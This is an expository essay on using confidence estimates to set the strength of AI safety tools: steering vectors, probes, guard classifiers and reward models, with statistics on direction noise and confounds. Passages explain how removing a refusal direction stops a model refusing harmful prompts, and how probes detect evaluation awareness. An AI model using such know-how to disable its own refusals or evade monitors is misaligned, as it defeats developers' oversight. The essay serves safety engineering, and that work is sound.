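# Using confidence estimates to set the strength of AI safety interventions

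## Safety tools that act on estimates, and three kinds of confidence

Developers rarely rely on a large language model's training alone to keep it from doing harm. They also alter its activations (the numbers it computes at each step) as it generates text, filter its inputs and outputs, and score its answers so that further training favours the better ones. These tools depend on something learned from examples, such as a direction among the activations or a score for harmfulness, and anything learned from examples contains error. Most tools act on a point estimate, a single best value used without any statement of how wrong it may be. Developers can instead measure how much confidence the estimate deserves and use that to set how strongly the tool steers, blocks or rewards.

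### Where each tool reduces a distribution to one number

A steering vector is a direction that an engineer adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. To build one, the engineer collects two contrasting sets of prompts, one that brings the behaviour out and one that does not, runs both through the model, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one mean from the other. If $h(x)$ is the activation on prompt $x$, and $P$ and $N$ are the two sets, the recipe in *AutoLexSteer* (2026) is

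$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h(x) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x), \qquad h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Some engineers also use negative values, which steer the model away from the behaviour (*Sweep Less, Steer More*, 2026).

When the examples come in matched pairs, each pair yields its own difference, and these differences point in somewhat different directions. Averaging them discards useful information about how widely they scatter. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, and found that vectors worked more reliably where the individual differences agreed with one another. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) also describes an older method that uses a single contrast pair,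 which leaves no scatter to measure. Engineers also commonly use a single value of the steering strength, $\alpha$, for every input. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies in which a fixed value steered some inputs too little and others too much.

Probes and guard classifiers detect a property without changing the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads those activations. In the simplest case, it computes a weighted sum of them and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Probes take little extra compute because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Google DeepMind runs them in its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. A guard classifier is a separate model, usually a fine-tuned language model, that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content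 Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how to get the probability of each label by rescaling the guard's scores for the words "safe" and "unsafe" so that they sum to one.

Both tools lose information at a threshold. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, define the probe's decision as 1 when the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. With $\tau$ at 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 have the same consequence, while 0.49 has none. Information is also lost earlier, when one probe is chosen from the many that would fit the same data, and this loss is easier to overlook. Kramár and colleagues trained probes from many random starting points and found that the results varied enough to make choosing among them worthwhile, but a deployed probe contains no information about the fits that weren't chosen.

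Developers fit a reward model to people's preferences between pairs of responses, then use its scores to train another model towards high-scoring responses. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, point to two places where this process loses information. The usual fitting method records only which response won, so a 51% preference and a 99% preference become the same label. The fitted model then returns one fixed number per response, but Hahami and colleagues argue that it should return a distribution over possible rewards. In their example, ten reward models score one suspect response, and eight give it a high reward while two flag it. Averaging the scores still gives a fairly high reward and removes the disagreement that might have warned the developers. If the two are right, training towards that average teaches the bad response.

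### Three kinds of confidence, and one Swahili question

Suppose a company trains a harm detector on English chat messages and uses it to screen messages to a health assistant. A parent who has just found an open bottle of paracetamol writes in Swahili to ask how much is dangerous for a two-year-old. The detector returns a probability of 0.96 that the message is harmful, and the service blocks it. How confident the company should have been depends on what "confident" means, and here it can mean at least three things.

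Extraction confidence is how sure one is that a learned direction, classifier or reward function captures the intended property. For the company, this means how sure it is that the detector measures harm rather than something that happened to accompany harm in the English examples. Detection confidence is the tool's estimate of the probability that the current input or response has the property, which is 0.96 in the company's case. Data support is how close the current input is to the data the company used to fit the tool, and it is poor for a medical question in Swahili. Detection confidence and data support change with every message, while extraction confidence stays the same because it is a property of the tool.

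The Swahili question combines high detection confidence with low support, and there is good evidence that this combination is common. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models that return a probability for each option of a question, using matched items in English and 13 other languages. On the English items, confidence exceeded accuracy by only 0.4 points on average, though individual models ranged from 6.4 points too low to 5.7 too high. On content-safety questions in the other languages, accuracy fell by 4.3 points but confidence fell by only 1.3. The widest gap for any language and subject was 11.6 points, for safety questions in Swahili. So even if the extraction is sound and the probability is trustworthy in English, that does not protect the parent. Steering has the same problem. A prompt can align strongly with the direction an engineer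 wants to suppress while resembling nothing in the contrast data, so *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) computes a separate factor for support.

Suppose instead that a nurse asks in English what dose of insulin would be fatal, and the detector returns 0.55. The training data contain plenty of English medical questions, and the detector may measure harm well, but the same message could come from someone planning to hurt a person. Extraction confidence and support are therefore high, while detection confidence is low. Ambiguous questions may not explain every error of this sort, though. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), two guard classifiers each blocked more than 98% of harmful medical queries, but Llama-Guard also blocked 6.4% of the benign clinical ones, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma. Both guards received the same queries, so ambiguity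 in the queries cannot explain the difference.

The hardest case to notice has high detection confidence and high support but low extraction confidence. Suppose the company's harmful examples were full of words like "overdose" and its harmless ones were small talk. An English question about overdoses would closely resemble the training examples and get a very confident score, even though the detector had learned to recognize vocabulary rather than harm. *AutoLexSteer* warns that steering vectors can have the same problem, because the two prompt sets often differ in length, syntax or answer format as well as in the intended concept, and the direction may pick up any of these differences.

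*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) shows how large this problem can be even with careful data. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on 450 prompts in which alarming words appear in both harmful and benign requests ("How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?"). On held-out prompts of that kind, the probes clearly outperformed a classifier that used only the text. On a second English collection, they flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. That seems right, but other authors wrote the second collection using a different method, so some of the errors may have occurred because the training data contained too few similar prompts. The experiment does not separate these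 two causes.

The kinds of confidence can also be hard to separate in practice. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a guard classifier, reports that in preliminary tests harmful prompts went undetected far more often in translation than in English. To fix this, an early design translated the harmful training examples but left the harmless ones in English. The resulting classifier was nearly certain that the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" was harmful. A crude check of support by language would have passed the sentence, because the training data included Chinese. But all of that Chinese was harmful, and the classifier had learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. Support has to include both harmful and harmless examples, because the extraction itself goes wrong when either is missing.

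*Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) makes a related division between uncertainty about a model's parameters, which more training data reduces; uncertainty in the data, where the classes overlap; and distributional uncertainty, where the input is unlike the training data. Malinin and Gales's central observation also applies to safety classifiers. If a classifier returns 0.5 for harmful and 0.5 for safe, nobody can tell from those numbers whether the case is a familiar hard one or an unfamiliar one. The nurse's question and a Swahili question might both come back at 0.5. A second opinion from a stronger model or a person would help with the nurse's question, but for the Swahili one the company needs Swahili training data, and it should put little weight on the score until it has that data.

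The match with extraction confidence is looser. More data of the same kind will reduce the uncertainty about a detector's parameters, but if "overdose" accompanies harm in every example, a million more examples will only fix the detector more firmly on the wrong property. The boundaries between the kinds also depend on what information is available. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with a coin toss, which counts as irreducible chance until someone measures the coin's physical state, when much of that chance becomes missing knowledge. Similarly, the nurse's question is ambiguous on its text alone, but much less so to a system that can see the rest of the conversation.

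### Hard and graded interventions

Confidence matters only if it can alter what a tool does. A hard intervention is one that a tool either applies fully or does not apply, usually by a threshold. A graded intervention varies in strength with confidence. Steering shows the difference most plainly, because $\alpha$ can take any value. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, attach a small detector to each layer they steer. It returns a number $h$ between 0 and 1, the probability that the current piece of text shows the unwanted behaviour, and the new activation is a blend:

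$$(1-h)\times\text{original activation} + h\times\text{steered activation}.$$

Steering is very weak at $h = 0.1$ and nearly full strength at $h = 0.9$. Earlier conditional methods, such as CAST, compare a similarity score with a threshold and then steer either fully or not at all, which amounts to restricting $h$ to 0 or 1.

A guard that only blocks or passes messages can still have a graded effect if the service answers doubtful cases more cautiously or sends them to a check that uses more compute. Any graded tool depends on the quality of its confidence estimates. The blend above uses detection confidence alone, so if the detector returned 0.96 for harmless text in an unfamiliar language, the text would receive 96% of the push.

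A tool is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes at 80% confidence are correct. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested their detector and report that it was calibrated. Liu and colleagues found that the nine guard classifiers they tested in 2024 tended to be overconfident. A tool can also be calibrated on one body of data but not on another. The models that Du and colleagues tested were, on average, close to calibrated in English but less well calibrated in other languages.

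### When is the best estimate enough?

Economists have debated a version of this problem for decades. In *Econometrics For Decision Making*, Manski (2019) uses the term "as-if optimization" for estimating an unknown quantity and then choosing the action that would be best if the estimate were true. Its defenders usually appeal to large samples, in which the estimate converges on the true value. Manski replies that decision-makers have finite samples, and convergence in the limit does not prove that a decision is good at their sample size. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) takes the middle position that as-if optimization may appeal for its simplicity when the estimate is precise, but is undesirable when it is imprecise. Adding a steering vector from a few dozen contrast pairs to every input at a fixed strength is as-if optimization, as is blocking an input at an estimate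 of 0.51.

Taking the confidence into account sometimes leads to better action than using the best estimate alone, but not always. Suppose a traveller's best guess is that the trip to the gate will take 100 minutes. If she leaves exactly 100 minutes ahead, she will miss about half her flights. Missing a flight is much worse than waiting for one, so she should leave earlier, and how much earlier depends on how uncertain the trip is. But if being ten minutes early were exactly as bad as being ten minutes late, and the trip were as likely to run over as under, the best guess would give the right departure time and tracking the uncertainty would not help her. A wrong idea of the uncertainty could even leave her worse off than the best guess alone, for example by making her leave many hours too early.

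## Measuring confidence in an extracted direction

An extracted direction can mislead an engineer in two ways. It may be noisy, so that another batch of similar examples would have produced a different direction, or it may be stable and still capture the wrong property. A four-step procedure checks for both:

1. Resample the contrast pairs, recompute the direction each time, and report the spread of the cosines between the results. A cosine of 1 means that two directions coincide, and 0 means that they are at right angles.
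2. Measure how closely each pair's own difference agrees with the mean of all the differences.
3. Test the direction on examples that played no part in fitting it, including some that other people wrote for other purposes.
4. Remove the direction from the model's activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

Steps 1 and 2 measure noise. Steps 3 and 4 test whether the direction has anything to do with the intended property.

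### The sampling error of a difference in means

Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two means that unlimited data would give. An engineer computes $v$ from $n_1$ examples on one side and $n_2$ on the other, so the error is $e = v - \delta$. Suppose that the examples are independent draws and that activations have the same covariance matrix $S$ on both sides. Averaging $n_1$ draws divides their covariance by $n_1$, so the two means have covariances $S/n_1$ and $S/n_2$. These add when the engineer subtracts one mean from the other, which gives $e$ the covariance $S(1/n_1 + 1/n_2)$. The expected squared length of $e$ is the sum of the variances of its coordinates, which is the trace of that matrix:

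$$E\|e\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}(S)\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right).$$

Here $\mathrm{tr}(S)$ is the total variance of the activations over all coordinates. A language model's activations have thousands of coordinates, so the total can be large even if each one varies little. With that many dimensions, the error will usually be nearly at right angles to $\delta$, unless a few directions hold most of the variance. Pythagoras then gives the cosine between the estimate and the truth:

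$$\cos(v, \delta) \approx \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sqrt{\|\delta\|^2 + E\|e\|^2}}.$$

If the true difference has norm 10 and the total variance is 1600, then with 32 examples per side the expected squared error is $1600 \times 2/32 = 100$, so the error is typically as long as the true difference. The cosine between the estimated and true differences is then $10/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees. With 512 examples per side, the expected squared error falls to 6.25 and the cosine rises to about 0.97.

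Measurements agree with the formula. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) estimates directions from ten independent runs at each sample size and sums the variances of the coordinates, which equals $E\|e\|^2$. This variance followed a $1/N$ decline more closely for differences in means than for directions from other extraction methods. In two layers of the language model BERT, the fitted curves had almost no constant term, so the variance was approaching zero as $N$ grew.

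In practice $\delta$ is unknown, but its length is easy to estimate. On average, $\|v\|^2$ exceeds $\|\delta\|^2$ by the expected squared error, so the engineer can estimate $\|\delta\|^2$ by subtracting that error from $\|v\|^2$. Without this correction, the estimate for the 32-example direction above would be 200 instead of 100. For matched pairs, the expected squared error is the total variance of the pair differences divided by the number of pairs. It is usually smaller than for unpaired prompts, because pairing cancels whatever the two prompts have in common.

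### Resampling the contrast pairs

The best-known way to resample is the bootstrap. The engineer draws as many examples as the original set contains, with replacement, recomputes the direction, and repeats this a few hundred times. The average cosine between the recomputed directions and the original one measures stability. With small samples, it overstates how close the original direction is to the true one. Error has already made $v$ longer than $\delta$, so the further error in each bootstrap result changes its direction less. In the example with 32 examples per side, the average bootstrap cosine is about $\sqrt{200/300}$, or 0.82, while the cosine between $v$ and $\delta$ is only 0.71.

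Splitting the data in half avoids the problem, because the two halves have independent errors. If the directions from the two halves have cosine $r$, the direction from the full sample has a cosine of about $\sqrt{2r/(1+r)}$ with the truth. A single split is itself noisy, so it helps to average $r$ over many random splits. For the worked example, the expected values are:

| Examples per side | Cosine to the truth | Average bootstrap cosine | Cosine between two halves |
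|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 128 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 512 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

The engineer also has to resample the right unit. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply 5 pairs of contrasting prompts to each of 100 questions. The resulting 500 differences per concept aren't independent, because many share a question or a prompt pair. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) addresses the same problem for statistics on pairs of mathematical structures. Resampling individual pairs would make the intervals too narrow, so the paper resamples structures and recomputes the statistic on all pairs among them. For a steering vector, the equivalent is to resample whole questions, and whole prompt pairs too if the interval is meant to cover new prompts.

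Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested how well a small sample of prompts recovers a refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B, one of Google's open models. Their reference direction is the mean activation on 11,872 harmful prompts that the model refused, minus the mean on 8,048 benign prompts that it answered. They recomputed the direction 100 times from subsamples of 32 prompts of each kind. The cosine with the reference averaged 0.96 and never fell below 0.90, although a table in the same paper gives an average of 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison. Both averages are well above the 0.71 in the worked example. By the formula, they imply that the squared difference between refusing and answering, relative to the variance, is five to twelve times as large as in that example. Thirty-two examples per side may therefore be plenty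 for refusal, but this result is weak evidence about subtler behaviours.

The results for benign refusals are harder to interpret because the comparisons use different references. The benign-refusal direction contrasts benign prompts that the model wrongly refused with benign prompts that it answered. Its cosine with the reference above averages only 0.10, but that reference is for harmful refusals, so the low figure shows that the two contrasts differ, not that either is unstable. Joad and colleagues also built a reference for benign refusals from XSTest, a separate test set with many safe prompts that sound dangerous, and the direction's cosine with that reference was about 0.15. In a split-half test, however, repeated estimates of the direction agreed at 0.77.

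The direction for benign refusals therefore reproduces fairly well within one body of data and hardly at all in another. The XSTest reference rests on only 23 refused prompts, so it must contain a lot of sampling error. Sampling error can't fully explain the mismatch, though, because the harmful-refusal direction had a cosine of 0.53 with the same reference, which would not have happened if the reference were pure noise. The harmful-refusal direction also changed between datasets, with a cosine of 0.70 to an XSTest reference for the same contrast, built from 161 refused and 194 answered prompts. Reporting only the 0.96 from resampling would badly overstate how well the direction carries over to new data.

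Overlap between samples can also make a direction look more stable than it is. Joad and colleagues report average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99 between directions for the same category of refusal, but the hate-speech category has only about 50 prompts, so any two draws of 32 share at least 14. Braun compared vectors from small subsets with the vector from all 500 pairs. Most of the 36 behaviours passed a cosine of 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150, but these results are probably slightly optimistic because the 500 pairs included the subsets.

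### Agreement among the pairs

Directional agreement is the average cosine between each pair's difference and the mean of all the differences. It is too high in small samples because each difference is part of the mean. Ten unrelated differences of equal length, for example, would each have a cosine of about 0.32 with their mean. Robertson and colleagues instead average the cosines between differences from separate pairs, and this average is about zero when the differences are unrelated.

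Braun's evidence that agreement predicts reliable steering comes from one model, Llama 2-7B-Chat. For each behaviour, Braun computed a vector from 250 pairs at layer 13 and steered the model on 500 other questions. Braun then measured how much steering raised the model's raw score for the answer that shows the behaviour, relative to its score for the other answer. Steering lowered this relative score on about a third of the questions, with a range of 3% to 50% across behaviours. For the six behaviours that steered best, the average gain was 2.1 to 3.2 points, depending on the format of the training prompts, and steering lowered the relative score on roughly 10% to 23% of questions. For the six that steered worst, it lowered the score on about half. Higher agreement went with larger gains and with fewer questions on which steering lowered the score.

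In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested the idea on six models and 38 datasets. They compared two measures with steerability, defined as how fast the model's preference for the intended answer rises with steering strength on held-out questions. The first measure was directional agreement. The second was a signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the squared length of the mean difference by the total variance of the two sides. The same ratio determines the cosine in the sampling formula. Across datasets and layers, the correlation with steerability was 0.69 to 0.82 for the signal-to-noise ratio and 0.63 to 0.82 for directional agreement, depending on the model.

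Part of this correlation may be arithmetic, because differences that disagree cancel and shorten the mean, and a shorter vector pushes less at the same multiplier. Two results suggest that vector length doesn't explain all of the correlation. On the persona datasets where they checked, Bhattarai and Alhanai found that the full ratio predicted steerability better than the vector's length or the variance alone in five of the six models. Braun's count of questions that moved the wrong way also depends on the sign of the effect, which a shorter vector would not obviously change.

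Bhattarai and Alhanai also ran 6,000 simulations on artificial activations in which they knew the true direction. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the estimated direction matched the true one. This supports the formula, but the simulations have no confounds, because the unwanted features have the same distribution on both sides.

Agreement also determines how many pairs an engineer needs. Braun found that individual differences were about twice as long as their mean for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If the ratio is $k$, the variance of the differences is about $k^2 - 1$ times the squared length of the mean. This multiple is 3 when the ratio is two and 15 when it is four, so the less steerable behaviour needs about five times as many pairs for the same stability. With 30 pairs, the expected cosines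 would be 0.95 and 0.82. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a shorter account of the same experiments, that vectors computed from 5 to 30 examples vary enough to hide real differences between prompt formats.

However, agreement can only be compared fairly within one prompt format. Braun tried seven formats for the training prompts. When the positive prompts began with an instruction to show the behaviour and the negative ones with an instruction to avoid it, ten pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 on most datasets, but steering was no more reliable. This is probably because the same two instructions add the same difference to every pair, which raises agreement without improving the representation of the behaviour. Vectors from different formats had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86 with one another, yet they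 steered about equally well on average.

Researchers disagree about what low agreement means. Braun concludes that some behaviours don't correspond to a single direction, so no fixed vector will steer them well. Robertson and colleagues reply that a useful single direction often exists but takes a lot of searching to find, and that a concept that steers poorly at one fixed layer and strength may steer well at another. They searched over layers and strengths, and restricting the search to the 15 layers with the highest agreement cut the number of trials needed to get within 5% of the best result by 39.8% on average.

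Even so, some concepts stayed difficult. Robertson and colleagues measured how much the direction rotates from one question to another, rather than how much it varies across prompts for the same question. Concepts with more rotation had slower searches (a correlation of 0.44) and worse steering at the best setting found (−0.46). These correlations are moderate and consistent with both views. More examples or better prompts will reduce the noise across prompts, but averaging cannot remove a real rotation. An engineer who finds one can fit separate directions for separate contexts, or steer less, depending on how strong the evidence is.

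### Keeping a distribution over directions

An engineer can keep a set of plausible directions instead of one direction and a stability score. *Cartesian Statistics on Spheres* (2025) shows how to build a bootstrap confidence cone, which contains all directions within some angle of the estimated axis. The method treats a direction and its opposite as the same axis, so a steering vector needs a one-sided version because its sign matters. The method's justification also assumes a large sample, and a few dozen examples are a small sample in thousands of dimensions.

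A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution over the true difference before seeing the data. With a flat prior and roughly normal errors, the posterior is a normal distribution centred on $v$ with covariance $S(1/n_1 + 1/n_2)$. It is as overconfident as the bootstrap, with an average cosine of 0.82 in the 32-example case. A prior that gives more weight to shorter differences can correct this. If the expected squared length under the prior is 100, and both the prior and the noise are equal in all directions, the average cosine is 0.71, the correct value.

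*Curveball Steering* (2026) tries to measure uncertainty about curved structure in the activations. It trains several variational autoencoders (networks that compress activations into a few numbers and reconstruct them) from different random starting points, and uses their disagreement as the measure. But they all learn from the same activations, so their disagreement mostly reflects the random starting points and may be small even where there is little data.

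*Beyond Single Concept Vector* (2024) models a concept as a Gaussian distribution over vectors, whereas the classic method produces a single vector from the whole training set. This suits a concept that takes up several dimensions. But the distribution's width could come from sampling noise or from real variation between contexts, and the engineer would need a comparison like that of Robertson and colleagues to tell which. None of these methods can correct a fault that all the examples share.

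### A stable direction can be the wrong one

Resampling measures how close an extracted direction is to the average direction that the same kind of data would produce, and that average can itself be wrong. This is the most important limit on the methods so far, because high stability can look like success. Suppose the harmful prompts in a contrast set are also longer than the harmless ones, and that harmfulness and length each contribute a difference of norm 10, at right angles to each other, with the same total variance as before. With 512 examples per side, directions from two independent batches would have a cosine of about 0.97 with each other, but each would have a cosine of only 0.70 with the harmfulness direction. Unlimited data would raise the 0.70 to just 0.71, because the average direction reflects length as much as harmfulness.

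*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examines probes that researchers had used to detect whether a model represents a prompt as a test or as ordinary use. When ordinary prompts were in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice, a standard probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Training the probe on data where format and context varied independently cut this to 7.2%.

The confound can be less visible than format. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that directions for correctness, safety and social bias largely track the probability the model already assigns to each answer. They trained some correctness probes on questions where the model favoured the correct answer and others on questions where it favoured a wrong one, with correct labels in both sets. On the same held-out questions, probes trained on the first set beat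 a baseline that used the answers' average log-probability, while probes trained on the second set did worse than the baseline. In one model, a fixed vector meant to promote correct answers promoted wrong ones where the model already favoured them. Yu and colleagues chose the training pairs with the most extreme gaps in probability, so the experiment shows that such a direction can track probability instead of the intended property. It is less clear how much this happens with ordinary training data.

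A held-out test catches these faults only if the new data lack the confound. A random tenth of the original data will usually share it, because the formats and vocabulary are the same. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites probes for malicious inputs that scored above 98% on data like their training data but failed to generalize, because they had learned trigger words and instruction patterns. A threshold that Tsatsos set for a probe on one dataset did not transfer to another. It is better to build a test set that separates the property from the features that usually accompany it, for example by including harmless prompts that mention killing.

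Good detection still leaves the direction uncertain, and so does successful steering. Tsatsos found that probes from a base model ranked harmful and benign prompts about equally well in later versions of the model, even though the direction for harmful requests had rotated by up to 35 degrees. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found, for two models and five traits, that many different vectors had indistinguishable effects on behaviour. Joad and colleagues steered along eleven refusal directions, whose cosines with one another were typically 0.4 to 0.6. All of them raised refusals of harmful and benign prompts together in much the same way, but the wording of the refusals differed. In Gemma, one direction made the model say it lacked the ability, and another made it object on safety grounds.

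### Removing the direction

Steering shows that a push along a direction is sufficient to change behaviour. Whether the model needs that direction is a separate question, and the engineer tests it by removing the component of each activation that lies along it. If $u$ is the direction scaled to length 1, the new activation is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u.$$

If removing $u$ makes the behaviour rarer, the model was probably using something along $u$. If nothing changes, $u$ may only be correlated with the behaviour, and removing it won't work as a way to suppress the behaviour. A probe can still use $u$ to detect the behaviour, but its accuracy depends on a correlation that further training of the model could break.

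Joad and colleagues ran this test at every layer. When they removed the direction computed from safety refusals, the model stopped refusing most harmful prompts and almost never refused benign ones. But it still refused 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond its abilities, so these refusals evidently depend on other components too. Removing a direction computed from all eleven categories together suppressed refusal much more broadly. The directions therefore aren't interchangeable, although they had looked that way in steering.

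A removal test can fail because the estimated direction only partly matches the one the model uses. If the two have cosine $c$, removing the estimated direction leaves a fraction $1 - c^2$ of the true component. At a cosine of 0.71, about half remains. The estimate from 32 examples and the one mixed with prompt length would both fail this way, so the engineer should run the resampling check first. If the direction is stable, a confound is the more likely explanation, though the model may also represent the property in several directions or rebuild it in later layers.

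Passing the removal test is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing a direction that is half harmfulness and half length still removes half of the harmfulness, which may be enough to change behaviour. Removal can also damage the model generally, so the engineer should compare the result with the removal of random directions and check performance on unrelated tasks. The measured change also needs an error bar. If the refusal rate falls from 50% to 40% between two separate sets of 100 prompts, the 95% interval extends about 14 points either side of the observed drop, and so includes zero. Running the same prompts with and without the direction usually narrows the interval.

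## Setting steering strength from confidence

An engineer who has a steering direction and some idea of how good it is must still decide how strongly to apply it. A single strength for every input is too weak for some and too strong for others. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025) point out in *To Steer or Not to Steer?* that some inputs need no steering at all.

The steering strength needed can vary widely between inputs. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calculated how far activations had to move before a probe classified a concept as almost certainly present or almost certainly absent. The median distance was 3.6 to 12.4 units, depending on the dataset and on whether the concept was being added or removed. The 90th percentile was 21 to 67 units, and the maximum was 249.

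Steering too strongly can also badly damage abilities unrelated to the target. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* reports that a fixed vector meant to make LLaMA3.1-8B more truthful raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative from 43.0% to 61.0%, but reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 48.7% to 15.8%.

Extraction confidence can set the overall strength of a direction before anyone uses it. Detection confidence and data support can then adjust that strength for each input.

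### Shrinking a noisy direction

Suppose that adding the true difference $\delta$ would have exactly the right effect. The engineer has only the estimate $v = \delta + e$ and can add $cv$ for some multiplier $c$. If the error averages zero, the expected squared distance between what the engineer adds and what would have been right is

$$E\|cv - \delta\|^2 = (1-c)^2\|\delta\|^2 + c^2E\|e\|^2.$$

A smaller $c$ leaves out more of the intended push but also brings in less noise. Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives the best compromise:

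$$c = \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{\|\delta\|^2 + E\|e\|^2}.$$

In the earlier example, $\|\delta\|^2$ was 100. With 32 examples per side, the expected squared error was also 100, so $c$ is 0.5 and the engineer should add only half of the vector. With 512 examples per side, the expected squared error was 6.25, so $c$ is 0.94. Shrinking the vector cuts the expected squared error from 100 to 50 in the small sample, but only from 6.25 to 5.9 in the large one.

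This factor, $c$, is the square of the cosine between $v$ and $\delta$, and it can be estimated by resampling. If directions computed from random halves of the data have an average cosine of $r$ with each other, then $c$ is about $2r/(1+r)$. For 32 examples, the split-half value of 0.33 again gives a factor of about 0.5. Some engineers first rescale the vector to the intended length of the push, which removes the extra length that came from noise. The right factor is then the cosine itself, 0.71, instead of its square, 0.5.

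Squared error treats a missing push as being as bad as a sideways push of the same length. An engineer suppressing something dangerous may consider the missing push worse. If it is $w$ times as bad, $w$ multiplies $\|\delta\|^2$ in both places in the formula. With $w = 4$, the factor for 32 examples rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

Shrinking also achieves nothing if the engineer then tunes $\alpha$ for that one vector, because tuning will give the same final strength whatever $c$ was. Shrinking helps when a single $\alpha$ has to serve several vectors, such as one for each layer or behaviour, because the noisier vectors are then applied more weakly. It also helps when there is too little data to tune $\alpha$.

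Changing the multiplier cannot correct a biased direction. In the earlier case, prompt length contributed as much to the difference as harmfulness did. With 512 examples per side, the squared length of the average difference is 200 and the expected squared error is 6.25, so the formula gives 0.97 and the engineer pushes at almost full strength. A multiplier of 0.48 would bring the push closest to the harmfulness direction, but nobody could calculate it without already knowing about the confound. Even at 0.48, half of the push's squared length comes from prompt length. More examples of the same kind make the push slightly less accurate, because they raise $c$ towards 1.

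### Rules that respond to each input

Conditional activation steering (CAST), the all-or-nothing method mentioned earlier, converts detection confidence into a yes-or-no decision for the whole response. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tuned CAST to detect toxic text in three models. The best settings reached F1 scores of only 70% to 73% (F1 falls with both misses and false alarms), so CAST was applying either full steering or none based on a signal that was often wrong.

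GCAV, a rule that Gao and colleagues took from earlier work, uses the smallest push that brings a probe to a target probability. Let $z(h) = w \cdot h + b$ be the probe's raw score, which a logistic function turns into a probability, and let $z_0$ be the raw score at the target. Moving the activation one unit along $w$ raises the score by $\|w\|$. To remove a concept, the engineer therefore moves the activation along $w/\|w\|$ by

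$$\min\left\{0,\ \frac{z_0 - z(h)}{\|w\|}\right\},$$

which is zero if the probability is already at or below the target. For adding a concept, a maximum replaces the minimum.

MERA, the method of Hedström and colleagues, has the same geometry but a different target. Its probe predicts how wrong the model's answer will be, measured as one minus the probability of the correct label. If the predicted error $w \cdot h$ is above a limit $t$, the method adds

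$$\frac{t - w \cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\,w,$$

and otherwise it adds nothing. The push is proportional to the predicted error in excess of the limit.

Dynamically scaled activation steering (DSAS), whose blend of original and steered activations appeared earlier, multiplies the displacement by the detector's probability. The differences between these rules are easiest to see on one probe. Suppose that $\|w\|$ is 0.5, the full push is 10 units, the yes/no threshold is 0.5 and the target probability is 0.1. The sizes of the pushes are then:

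| Probe's probability | Yes/no gate | Smallest push to target | Dynamic scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 13.6 | 9.9 |
| 0.9999 | 10 | 22.8 | 10.0 |

The two graded rules give nearly the same push when the probe's confidence is in the middle of its range, but they differ near certainty. Dynamic scaling never exceeds the full push, while the smallest push needed to reach the target has no upper limit. An overconfident probe can therefore do the most damage under the smallest-push rule. Gao and colleagues set their targets at 0.9999 and 0.0001, which probably explains some of the very large pushes they found.

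All of these rules use detection confidence and treat the direction as exact. The smallest-push rule can even wrongly push harder when the probe is less certain. An engineer with little data may use strong regularisation, which keeps a probe's weights small and its probabilities moderate. Suppose this halves every weight of the probe in the table, and the offset $b$ too, leaving the direction unchanged. An activation that used to score 0.90 now scores 0.75, but the push needed to bring it to 0.1 grows from 8.8 to 13.2 units, because each unit of movement now changes the log-odds by half as much.

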